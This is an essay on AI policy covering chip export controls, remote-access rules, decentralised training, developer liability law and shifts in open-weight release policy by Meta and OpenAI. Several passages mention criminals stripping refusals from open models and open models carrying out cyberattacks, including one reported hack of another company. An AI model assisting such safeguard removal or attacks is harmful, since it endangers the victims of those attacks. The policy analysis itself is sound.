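Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued that export controls had failed. In May 2025 he told reporters that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%, and that the controls had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. He lobbied Washington to loosen the controls, and in January 2026 he won President Trump's approval to sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, according to the Associated Press report *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns*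 (2026).

Anthropic wants the opposite. After R1 appeared, Dario Amodei argued that cheaper training did not weaken the case for controls, because developers spend the savings on training better models and still want as many chips as they can get. In January 2026 he compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The two companies have also argued about smuggling. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia's chips. Anthropic was evidently right that large-scale smuggling happens, though one case does not show how much gets through.

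Both positions suit the companies that hold them, so it is more useful to examine the disagreement over how soon China could make enough good chips of its own.

Kristian Stout, in Truth on the Market, calls the controls expensive "speed bumps". He thinks Chinese chips are perhaps a generation behind but catching up, and that China can partly make up for weaker chips with its abundant electricity. He also cites a study of a 2007 American rule that restricted sales of certain technologies to China. Imports fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Patents measure effort better than success, so the study does not establish that China caught up sooner, but it is a good reason to expect controls to become less effective over time. Stout accepts that even a delay can be valuable if the United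 States uses it well, but he fears that the rest of the world will meanwhile settle on Chinese hardware and software.

Kimi K3 gives some support to both sides. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, he also said it had relied on export-controlled Nvidia servers accessed through Thailand. If this is true, the controls did not prevent a Chinese company from building a near-frontier model, which supports Huang and Stout. It would also mean that one of China's best developers still wanted American chips enough to go abroad for them, and Anthropic can reasonably reply that the controls needed better enforcement.

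### The rule of November 2026

The enforcement problem became a scandal in the autumn. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies had discovered a close relationship between Huang and Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of the data-centre company Megaspeed, and had concluded that she was passing information to Beijing. Singapore-based Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia's chips, already faced claims that it had illegally shipped some to China. On 8 November Trump announced that the FBI was investigating, and four days later Huang resigned. China denies trying to ensnare him. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that secrets had leaked, and Megaspeed had earlier said there was no evidence of illegal exports.

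The Commerce Department released its rule on remote access a few days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presents the rule as the first policy response to the scandal, but The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that officials were already finishing it. The scandal probably affected the rule's timing more than its contents. Unusually, BIS, the bureau that issued the rule, said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

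Previously, Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Thailand. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule requires a licence to export or transfer the chips, rather than to rent them out, if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent and meets certain conditions.

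The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed in a little under two months, so a rented cluster of that size would be well over the limit. A company that kept to 760 chips could do the same training in about five months. The rule would only delay another V3, but it would do more to hold back the much larger training runs that the best models now need.

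The rule also creates much work for people who have nothing to do with China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a requirement that data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect ownership. A data-centre owner in Brazil now depends on an American licence and may have to investigate a local customer's shareholders. The Commerce Department used a procedure that let the rule take effect before the public could comment.

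### Once the weights are public

After a developer publishes a model's weights, chip controls can still slow its work on the next model and limit how many copies of the published one a country can run. Kimi K3's weights fill the memory of 35 H100s, so 760 H100s could hold at most 21 copies. A government that wanted AI to do the work of a million officials or analysts would need far more chips.

A criminal gang needs only one copy of a model. It can rent 35 chips for a few days, a small fraction of the new rule's threshold, and it may be in a country the rule does not cover. Chip controls therefore address Amodei's fear of a powerful authoritarian state much better than his fear of misuse by individuals. Checks on cloud customers could help a little with individual misuse, but a company that knows a customer's name still may not know what the customer is running.

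Export controls on the weights themselves have become less likely. Stout notes that the export regulations generally do not cover software that anyone can freely download, and the November rule formally abolished the Biden-era category for the weights of powerful closed models. An essay in Just Security argues that controls on open models would require developers to check each recipient's identity, which would end open access but do little about misuse inside the United States.

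Chip controls may encourage open releases. Ball called China's open-weight strategy partly "an unintended byproduct" of the controls, and Moonshot's shortage of computing power after K3's launch is consistent with that view. But the controls also slow progress, so it isn't clear whether they raise or lower the overall risk of open weights being misused.

### Training without a data centre

Some programmers want to make central control of computing impossible by spreading training across machines that belong to many people. This is normally very slow because training requires far faster connections than the internet provides. Each chip works out corrections to the model from its own share of the text, and all the chips exchange corrections after every step.

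In 2023 a Google DeepMind team led by Arthur Douillard published DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication between training sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps, and then the sites combine their changes. With eight sites, the method worked about as well as ordinary training with 1/500 of the communication. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights at two bytes each, and a step takes ten seconds. Sending all the weights over a one-gigabit connection takes 160 seconds. Sending them after every step would make training take 17 times as long, while sending them every 500 steps would add about 3%.

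The startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model of that size, on machines in five countries. The company presents pooled computing as a way to keep a few companies from controlling the most powerful AI. But training INTELLECT-1 took only about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a fiftieth of what DeepSeek used to train V3, and contributors mostly supplied groups of data-centre chips rather than home computers. DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, so households couldn't use it to train a model the size of Kimi K3. Other methods divide the model between sites but require more communication between them.

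So decentralised training does not yet give amateurs the independence that Hughes's cypherpunks had. It could be more useful to a company trying to avoid a threshold. A Chinese developer might rent 700 H100s in each of ten unrelated data centres, all below the limit, and combine them with a method like DiLoCo. The November rule counts linked data centres together, including those linked digitally. But it describes facilities that share work as a unified whole, and operators may not know that a customer has connected them. A threshold based on a model's total training operations would not have this gap, as long as officials could identify whoever organised the training.

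### Who opposes which controls

| | Limits at home | Chips for China |
|---|---|---|
| Stout | Opposes bans on open models | Would drop controls that fail to achieve their aims |
| Montana's act and ALEC's testimony | Put the burden of proof on state and local government | Do not address them |
| White House AI Action Plan, 2025 | Few rules for developers, support for open weights | Stronger enforcement of chip controls |
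| Nvidia | Opposes restrictions on open weights | Fewer controls |
| Anthropic | Mandatory tests for capable models | Tighter controls |
| Buterin | An emergency cut in computing if milder measures fail | The same cut for every country |

Stout comes closest to opposing controls both at home and abroad, but his reasons are mostly practical. He thinks the controls do not work and that they protect a few American companies from competition. He also wants governments to "monitor the physical infrastructure", which a believer in an absolute right to compute would dislike. Rothbard's followers have the simpler objection that the state has no right to interfere if Nvidia wants to sell a chip and a Chinese company wants to buy it.

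Other supporters of free markets accept controls aimed at a hostile state. Adam Smith favoured free trade but defended laws that kept foreign ships out of much of Britain's trade, because he thought defence mattered more than wealth. Peter Thiel, an investor who has long called himself a libertarian, argued in 2019 that AI was a military technology and attacked Google for opening an AI laboratory in Beijing. His argument applies at least as well to chips, though he was not writing about them.

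A libertarian can consistently defend a Montanan's right to own a computer and support denying the Chinese army a data centre, because even a minimal state has to defend its citizens. But export licensing requires a company, usually an American one, to get permission before it sells abroad. Anyone who accepts that for chips accepts that a large enough danger can justify a licence. They can still oppose licences for publishing weights at home, but besides appealing to liberty, they need to show that the danger is smaller or that the licence would not work.

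Cyberlibertarians fought export controls on encryption in the 1990s, and many would also oppose controls on chips. Their best arguments against the encryption controls do not transfer easily, because a chip is not speech and nobody can copy one over the internet. Their case against the customer checks is stronger, since a cloud company that must identify everyone behind an account will also learn a good deal about people who have done nothing wrong.

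## Who should pay when a released model causes harm

People who object to export licences and customer checks often propose dealing with harm in court after it happens. Classical liberals have long defended this approach. Richard Epstein, an American legal scholar whom many libertarians admire, argued in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973) that people should normally pay for the harm they cause, even if they were careful. A lawsuit requires a victim and evidence, so officials do not have to guess in advance which inventions are dangerous.

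It is puzzling, then, that much of the market-libertarian camp in AI also opposes lawsuits against developers. Ramaswamy and Perault, writing for a16z, would not hold an open developer liable for what others do with its model. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when other people use their models unlawfully. Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026) calls the recommendation containing this request perhaps the most important of the plan's seven. The law firm Alston & Bird finds the request's intended scope unclear.

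One libertarian answer, from Rothbard, is that the criminal is responsible and the toolmaker is not. Another libertarian argument is that lawsuits can become a form of regulation. In the late 1990s, American cities sued gun makers over shootings. In 2005, Congress shielded the industry from most suits over criminal misuse, partly because it feared that legal costs would bankrupt companies that had obeyed the law.

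Both answers have some force, but they create a problem when the people who give them also oppose licensing. If nobody may check a model before release or sue its developer afterwards, victims can seek compensation only from the criminal who misused it, who probably has no money, and the developer has no legal reason to take care.

### Negligence, strict liability and other people's crimes

Under the rule of negligence, people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. California applies this rule to everyone, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* points out. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test for reasonable care, under which someone is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the chance of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

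Under strict liability, people pay for harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives and, in a modified form, to defective products. Strict liability gives a company a reason to consider whether to do something at all, as well as how carefully to do it. Under a negligence rule, victims bear any harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

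Suppose a gang downloads an open model, removes its refusals and uses it to steal a hospital's records. To win a negligence case against the developer, the hospital would have to show that the developer was careless, that this contributed to the theft, and that the connection was close enough for the law to count, which lawyers call proximate cause. Someone else's crime can break that connection, but not always. American courts have held landlords liable for assaults on tenants when the landlords knew about earlier attacks and did nothing to secure the building.

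Nobel and colleagues think the developer of an open model would have several good defences. It gave up control of the model by publishing the weights, and it can argue that nobody knows how to build safeguards users cannot remove. Courts often refuse claims for purely financial losses, and open-source licences disclaim all liability. A company that publishes its safety tests and internal records, however, gives future plaintiffs evidence. The law may therefore penalise developers less for irreversibly releasing dangerous weights than for being open about the dangers.

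Some of these defences are weaker than they look. The licence does not bind the hospital, which never accepted it. A developer can also take precautions that do not depend on users' cooperation, such as filtering the training data or keeping a particular model private. But the hospital would have trouble proving which model the gang used and that the gang would have failed without it.

### When the harm is larger than the developer

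Even a certain victory in court may be worth very little. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. If a $2 million precaution would halve that chance, it would reduce the expected harm by $5 million, and a developer that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test.

Now suppose the developer has $50 million in assets. It cannot lose more than that, however great the damage, so under strict liability it expects to pay only $5,000. The precaution would reduce this to $2,500. A developer that cared only about money would not spend $2 million to save $2,500.

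A negligence rule gives developers a slightly stronger incentive to take the precaution than strict liability does, because a careful developer owes nothing. Taking the precaution then saves the full $5,000, which is still far less than the precaution costs. For the precaution to pay for itself, the developer would need assets of about $20 billion under negligence or $40 billion under strict liability. Meta and Microsoft are rich enough, but few other companies that publish weights are. Conscience, reputation and fear of prosecution may still make a small developer careful.

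A law could require developers to buy insurance before they release a powerful model. If the insurer can see whether a developer has taken the precaution, and sets its premium at the amount it expects to pay out, the developer's reasons change as follows:

| Rule | What the $2 million precaution saves the developer |
|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | $2,500 |
| Negligence, no insurance | $5,000 |
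| Strict liability, $1 billion of insurance | $50,000 |
| Strict liability, $16 billion of insurance | $800,000 |
| Strict liability, $100 billion of insurance | $5 million |

Only the last of these makes the precaution worthwhile, and no insurer would sell that much cover to one company. The $16 billion is roughly what the American nuclear industry can pay after an accident, through private insurance and a pool to which every reactor's owner contributes. Insurers would also struggle to set the price. They can use centuries of data to price fire cover, but they have no data on pandemics that began with a language model. But modest cover could work well for ordinary accidents, which are more likely and have much smaller possible losses. Insurers are already paying attention to such claims. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters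 to follow state proposals that might create new ways to sue.

Compulsory insurance is also a kind of advance permission, since a developer that no insurer will cover cannot release its model. A market libertarian might still prefer insurers to officials, because insurers compete for customers and lose their own money when they are wrong.

A safety rule avoids the problem of small assets. If the law requires the $2 million precaution, the developer has to take it whether it has $50 million or $50 billion, and society gains $3 million after the cost. But officials have to know how well the precaution works. If it reduced the risk by only 10%, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, for a net loss of $1 million. The economist Steven Shavell described this trade-off in 1984. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risks better than officials do, and safety rules work better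 when companies could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge is therefore a good reason to prefer lawsuits for most uses of AI, but a weak one for a catastrophe that would cause far more damage than the defendant could pay for.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to rely more on the courts. If a small accident shows that a developer was running a much larger risk, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would then pay while it still has money. In the example, though, a court could collect at most $50 million after a small accident. If the precaution also halved the chance of such accidents, it would pay for itself only where that chance had been above 8%. Weil's proposal works better for risks with frequent small accidents, such as hacking, than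 for biological weapons.

### SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which would have combined safety rules with liability. The governor vetoed it the next month. The bill's final text covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million. No open-weight model of the time was that large. Meta's biggest Llama had used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

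Before training such a model, its developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, a simple version of the marginal-risk test. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.

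These duties also covered derivatives, meaning copies and most altered versions. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became its new developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That computing threshold is nine times what DeepSeek used to train V3 from scratch, so the original developer would have remained answerable for almost everything that others did to its weights. Read literally, one clumsily drafted clause defined a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost over $10 million, which would have left out the cheap retraining that worries people most. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* took the computing threshold as the dividing line.

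The attorney general could seek damages and, for a first violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. If that computing cost $100 million, the penalty could reach $10 million. A large developer could recreate the example above, and limit its own losses, by publishing its weights through a subsidiary with $50 million, so the bill required courts to ignore corporate structures that companies had unreasonably designed to avoid liability.

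Supporters argued that most of this was already law. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that developers already owed reasonable care under ordinary negligence rules, and that the bill mainly clarified what this meant for the largest models. Anthropic had obtained an amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices until a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The amendment brought the bill closer to the approach classical liberals prefer, in which lawsuits follow harm, but made it less useful against a developer that could not pay damages.

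Open-source advocates who opposed the bill thought it punished the wrong people. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has founded several AI companies, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and argued for regulating the finished product. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford warned that developers would stop releasing models if they were held responsible for other people's misuse. According to Nobel and colleagues, developers of open-weight frontier models could not have met the bill's continuing duties once the weights were public.

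The final text partly met this last objection. The shutdown duty would have applied only to copies under the developer's control, and the developer would have had to take reasonable care, not guarantee safety. But the developer would also have had to assess how risky the model was without its safeguards, as OpenAI later did voluntarily with gpt-oss. This requirement could have blocked the most dangerous open models, as opponents argued, but it would not have ended open releases altogether.

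Governor Gavin Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

### Transparency laws that leave liability alone

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener, which took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require developers to make derivatives safe or to withhold a dangerous model, and it does not give victims of a catastrophe a new right to sue.

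New York and Illinois have followed. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions and enforcement as nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard. Only Illinois will require independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even there, legislators added an amendment clarifying that private citizens cannot sue under the law. The attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation, according to The X Radio, a local news outlet.

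Penalties of this size would not persuade the developer in the example to spend $2 million on a precaution that the law does not require. The published plans may matter more, because if most large developers say they test for a danger, a victim's lawyer can ask a jury why the defendant did not test for it.

### The shield that Illinois considered

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead have shielded frontier developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). A developer could also qualify for this protection by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Critical harms included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and at least $1 billion in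 property damage.

OpenAI supported the bill, and its spokesperson said it would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that liability for very dangerous activities typically does not require fault, let alone intention or recklessness. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

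Under the bill, a careless developer could have owed $900 million for an attack that did $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion. The bill would also have done almost nothing for the small projects that open-source advocates want to protect, because it covered only models built with more than $100 million of computing (Quartz, 2026). Its immunity was worth most to the few companies that could actually pay for the damage. In the worked example, immunity saves a developer with $50 million just $5,000, while a developer with $100 billion saves up to $10 million and loses its financial reason to take the precaution.

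SB 3444 did not become law in the spring session. BillTrack50 (2026) shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026 and records no vote by either chamber. Other states have considered milder protection. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes bills that would protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, and others that would treat an unreasonably dangerous AI system as a defective product.

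### Congress considers both directions

The main federal proposal to expand liability is the *AI LEAD Act*, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let victims sue over a careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also impose strict liability for a defective system that was unreasonably dangerous when people used or misused it in a foreseeable way. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, the Transparency Coalition, which supports the bill, noted that product liability already covers everything "from car brakes to aspirin".

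The bill's liability sections do not exempt open-source developers. A developer would escape strict liability for harm that resulted solely from a "substantial modification", but only if it had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Open licences authorise almost any change, and developers now anticipate that someone will remove a model's refusals. The bill would also make terms that unreasonably limit liability unenforceable, which could affect the disclaimer in nearly every open-source licence.

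A developer's liability could also pass to whoever deployed the system if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. An American startup that built a product on Kimi K3 might then have to pay for Moonshot's mistakes. That would encourage the startup to test the model, and perhaps to choose an American one instead.

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, proposed limited immunity for AI developers. Under the U.S. Senate's *RISE Act of 2025* (2025), a developer would be immune when a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional used its model to serve a client and the model made an error. The developer would have to publish a description of the model and its basic instructions, explain its known weaknesses, and update these documents within 30 days of finding a serious new weakness. Recklessness would still be punishable. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation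 to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis insists that this is not "blanket immunity". She is right, since the bill would not protect an open developer from a claim over hacking or a biological attack. It sensibly gives responsibility to a professional who can check the answer before a patient or client relies on it.

Both bills were still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* and *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*. They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected topics, listed only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act on intimate images published without consent.

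Lawmakers made more proposals in the autumn. Stan reported in September that Senate negotiators, who had not yet published any text, were discussing a duty of care that would make developers design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the act as draft legislation.

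The CLAIM Act's attention to third parties matters for open weights because the victims of a misused model have usually never dealt with its developer. The idea also has better prospects in the next Congress, since Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing a bill on company liability, according to a Reuters report carried in EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). President Trump could still veto the bill.

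### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union has gone further than Congress. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. People can claim compensation without proving carelessness if a defective product injures them, damages their private property or destroys their personal data. Businesses cannot claim under the directive, so the hospital in the earlier example would have to rely on other law.

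The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model for free is not liable under it. If a company builds that model into a product, the company is liable for the model's defects. These rules also address much of Nobel and colleagues' complaint that the directive fails to distinguish commercial manufacturers from people who develop components before anyone sells them.

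The exemption is probably less useful to well-known AI companies. The directive describes open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and redistribute, but many open-weight releases withhold training code or restrict large users. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service may also be acting commercially. Courts have not yet decided how the open-source and noncommercial conditions apply to model weights.

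A model is also probably not defective merely because a criminal finds it useful, just as a knife is not defective because it is sharp. A chatbot that recommends a fatal dose to a patient might be defective, so the directive will probably matter more for accidents than for deliberate attacks. National law still largely governs claims that a developer was careless, since the European Commission abandoned a separate directive on AI liability in 2025.

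### Whether to shield open developers

The best argument for a shield is that an open developer pays for the harm its model does but collects little of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $30 million to the public, earns its developer $3 million through consulting, and carries the same $10 million of expected harm as in the earlier example. Under strict liability, a developer rich enough to pay for all the harm would lose money by releasing the model. Even if it took the $2 million precaution, it would expect to pay $5 million in damages and so lose $4 million. It would keep the weights private, although the public would have been much better off with them. A closed developer could cover the same costs by raising its prices.

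Companies that build products on a released model can also often prevent ordinary accidents more cheaply than its developer can. A hospital supplier knows that its product will suggest drug doses and can test it for that purpose, while the developer may not know that the supplier exists. Nobel and colleagues add that small teams cannot afford to fight a lawsuit even if they would win, so broad liability could leave the market to large companies.

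The best reply is that this is an argument against strict liability, and a negligence rule would avoid most of the problem. In the same example, a developer that spent $2 million on the precaution would owe nothing more and still make $1 million, so it would publish the model. With complete immunity, the developer would also publish the model, but without taking the precaution.

The law also can't always rely on later users or distributors of a model to prevent harm, because when someone misuses it deliberately, the original developer may be the last party both able and willing to reduce the danger.

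The argument for a shield is stronger for ordinary errors in products that other companies build than for catastrophic misuse, where the reply is stronger. A law could protect open developers from claims over such products, and treat a developer as careful if it had tested a highly capable model to a published standard before release. Volunteers with small models would then face little risk of liability. But the developer with $50 million would still have almost no financial reason to test unless the law required it, and a judgment against Moonshot would be hard to collect in China. A market libertarian who wants courts to deal with the largest risks therefore has to accept compulsory insurance, compulsory precautions or harm that nobody pays for.

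## Whether positions change when the evidence changes

Arguments about liability, chips and publication all depend partly on how much harm open models are likely to do, and the evidence on that changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 no open model could carry out a cyberattack by itself, but by the autumn of 2026 one could build working attacks on a web browser. People whose positions rest on an estimate of danger should have become more cautious, or be able to explain why they did not. Several prominent people and companies changed position, though not always toward caution.

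### Why timing is weak evidence

The timing of a change of position rarely shows whether new evidence of danger or a new commercial interest caused it, because the same event often brings both. A much better model can do more harm, and it also earns more if its developer keeps it private. When a rival publishes an equally good model, keeping one's own private protects the public less and also earns less. An honest company and a purely selfish one would therefore tend to open and close their models at the same times.

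A statement against a company's own interest is stronger evidence of its motives than a well-timed change of position. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to follow evidence or profit. After a big improvement in its models, a company that follows evidence has a 60% chance of closing them, and one that follows profit has a 50% chance. Seeing the company close its models raises the observer's estimate that it follows evidence from 50% to only about 55%. If the company instead says something that will cost it money, which 20% of evidence-followers would do but only 2% of profit-followers, the estimate rises to about 91%.

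Public positions on AI regulation rarely reflect principle alone. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI supported SB 1047, California's bill on the largest AI models, while OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, as Scott Alexander recounted on Astral Codex Ten. The bill could have applied to xAI's future models, so supporting it might have been against the company's interests. But xAI was trying to catch up, and a law that slowed the leading companies might have helped it.

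It is also informative when people make a commitment before knowing whether keeping it will benefit them, or say in advance what result would change their minds. That result has to be specific enough for an outsider to check. Alexander, who supported SB 1047, complained that opponents who had called the bill an attempt at regulatory capture by the big AI companies did not reconsider when three of the biggest came out against it.

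### Meta

Meta has moved back and forth more than any other large developer.

| Date | Position | Evidence about risk | Meta's business | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Publishes Llama 3.1 and defends open source as safer | A week later the NTIA finds too little to justify limits | Sells advertising, not access to models | Wide access lets well-equipped defenders check attackers |
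| July 2025 | Will be "careful" about what it opens | Anthropic and OpenAI have added safeguards because they cannot rule out that new models would help make biological weapons | Llama 4 has disappointed, and Meta is hiring for an expensive new laboratory | Superintelligence will raise new safety concerns |
| April 2026 | Keeps Muse Spark closed | Anthropic has just restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic | Presents the closure as temporary |
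| August 2026 | Will resume open releases | Kimi K3 has completed a simulated attack on a company network | Still behind, and facing free Chinese rivals | Power should be spread widely, and the new laboratory is running |
| October 2026 | Publishes Muse Spark Open | GLM-5.3 has come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits | Many developers, but not all, may use the model free | The model met Meta's safety thresholds |

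Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's position in a 2024 open letter. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes his expectation that AI would stay so competitive that publishing one model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best. He acknowledged Meta's interest, writing that it did not make its money by selling access to models.

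In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would not publish a model if its abilities changed in kind and releasing it seemed irresponsible. Meta made this condition more specific in a February 2025 framework, which ruled out releasing a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber or biological attack.

In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* only that the company's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence would bring "novel safety concerns". He named no test and no model approaching that line, so his caution is not good evidence of learning. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, thought Meta might be preparing to publish less.

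Competition explains Meta's closed release of Muse Spark in April 2026 better than danger does. At first Meta offered outside developers only a private preview for selected partners, which Fortune (2026) considered more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. The Next Web (2026) thought Meta no longer wanted to share its designs while it was catching up. Investors seemed pleased, and Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that Meta's shares jumped 6%. But Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the same day to include new open models in the Muse family. He had evidently not concluded that openness was too dangerous.

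Mark Zuckerberg announced the return to open releases on 10 August, in the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He explained the timing by saying that the new laboratory was "up and running", a reason unrelated to risk. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people discuss. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay came out days after a Meta model had hacked another company.

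Several commercial motives could explain Meta's release of open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* adds that running AI had become much more expensive and that businesses wanted control of their models.

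A company could also honestly change its mind because the risk had fallen. Kimi K3's weights had been public for two weeks, so publishing a model of similar ability added much less danger in August than it would have in April. But this would justify releasing only models no more capable than those already public, and Zuckerberg argues for something much broader. He thinks wide access makes people safer because defenders will have more computing power than attackers. He made the same argument in 2024, when open models could do far less.

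In the August essay, Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples of biological or chemical misuse begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". This condition is weaker than what he said in 2024 because it is triggered by harm rather than by a dangerous ability, and by the time harm appears, the weights would be on other people's machines. He does not say how many examples would be enough or what Meta would do about them.

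Meta also still tests its models' abilities. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model met the release thresholds in Meta's current framework. Meta published results with the model but said the full evaluation report would follow. Zuckerberg has also given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. That could make the thresholds harder to relax, although he controls the company and can replace the directors.

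Meta published Muse Spark's weights in October, as it had promised in August. That suggests the promise was sincere, but it is little evidence that Meta responds to risk, since a company that ignored all evidence would also have kept the promise. Postponing the release to study Anthropic's September tests of GLM-5.3 would have been better evidence that it does.

### OpenAI

Before OpenAI had anything to sell, its founders already expected it to become less open. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who became its chief scientist, wrote to Elon Musk that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building powerful AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk. The email is good evidence that the later argument for secrecy did not originate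 in a desire for profit, though it also suggests that the early openness was not purely a matter of principle.

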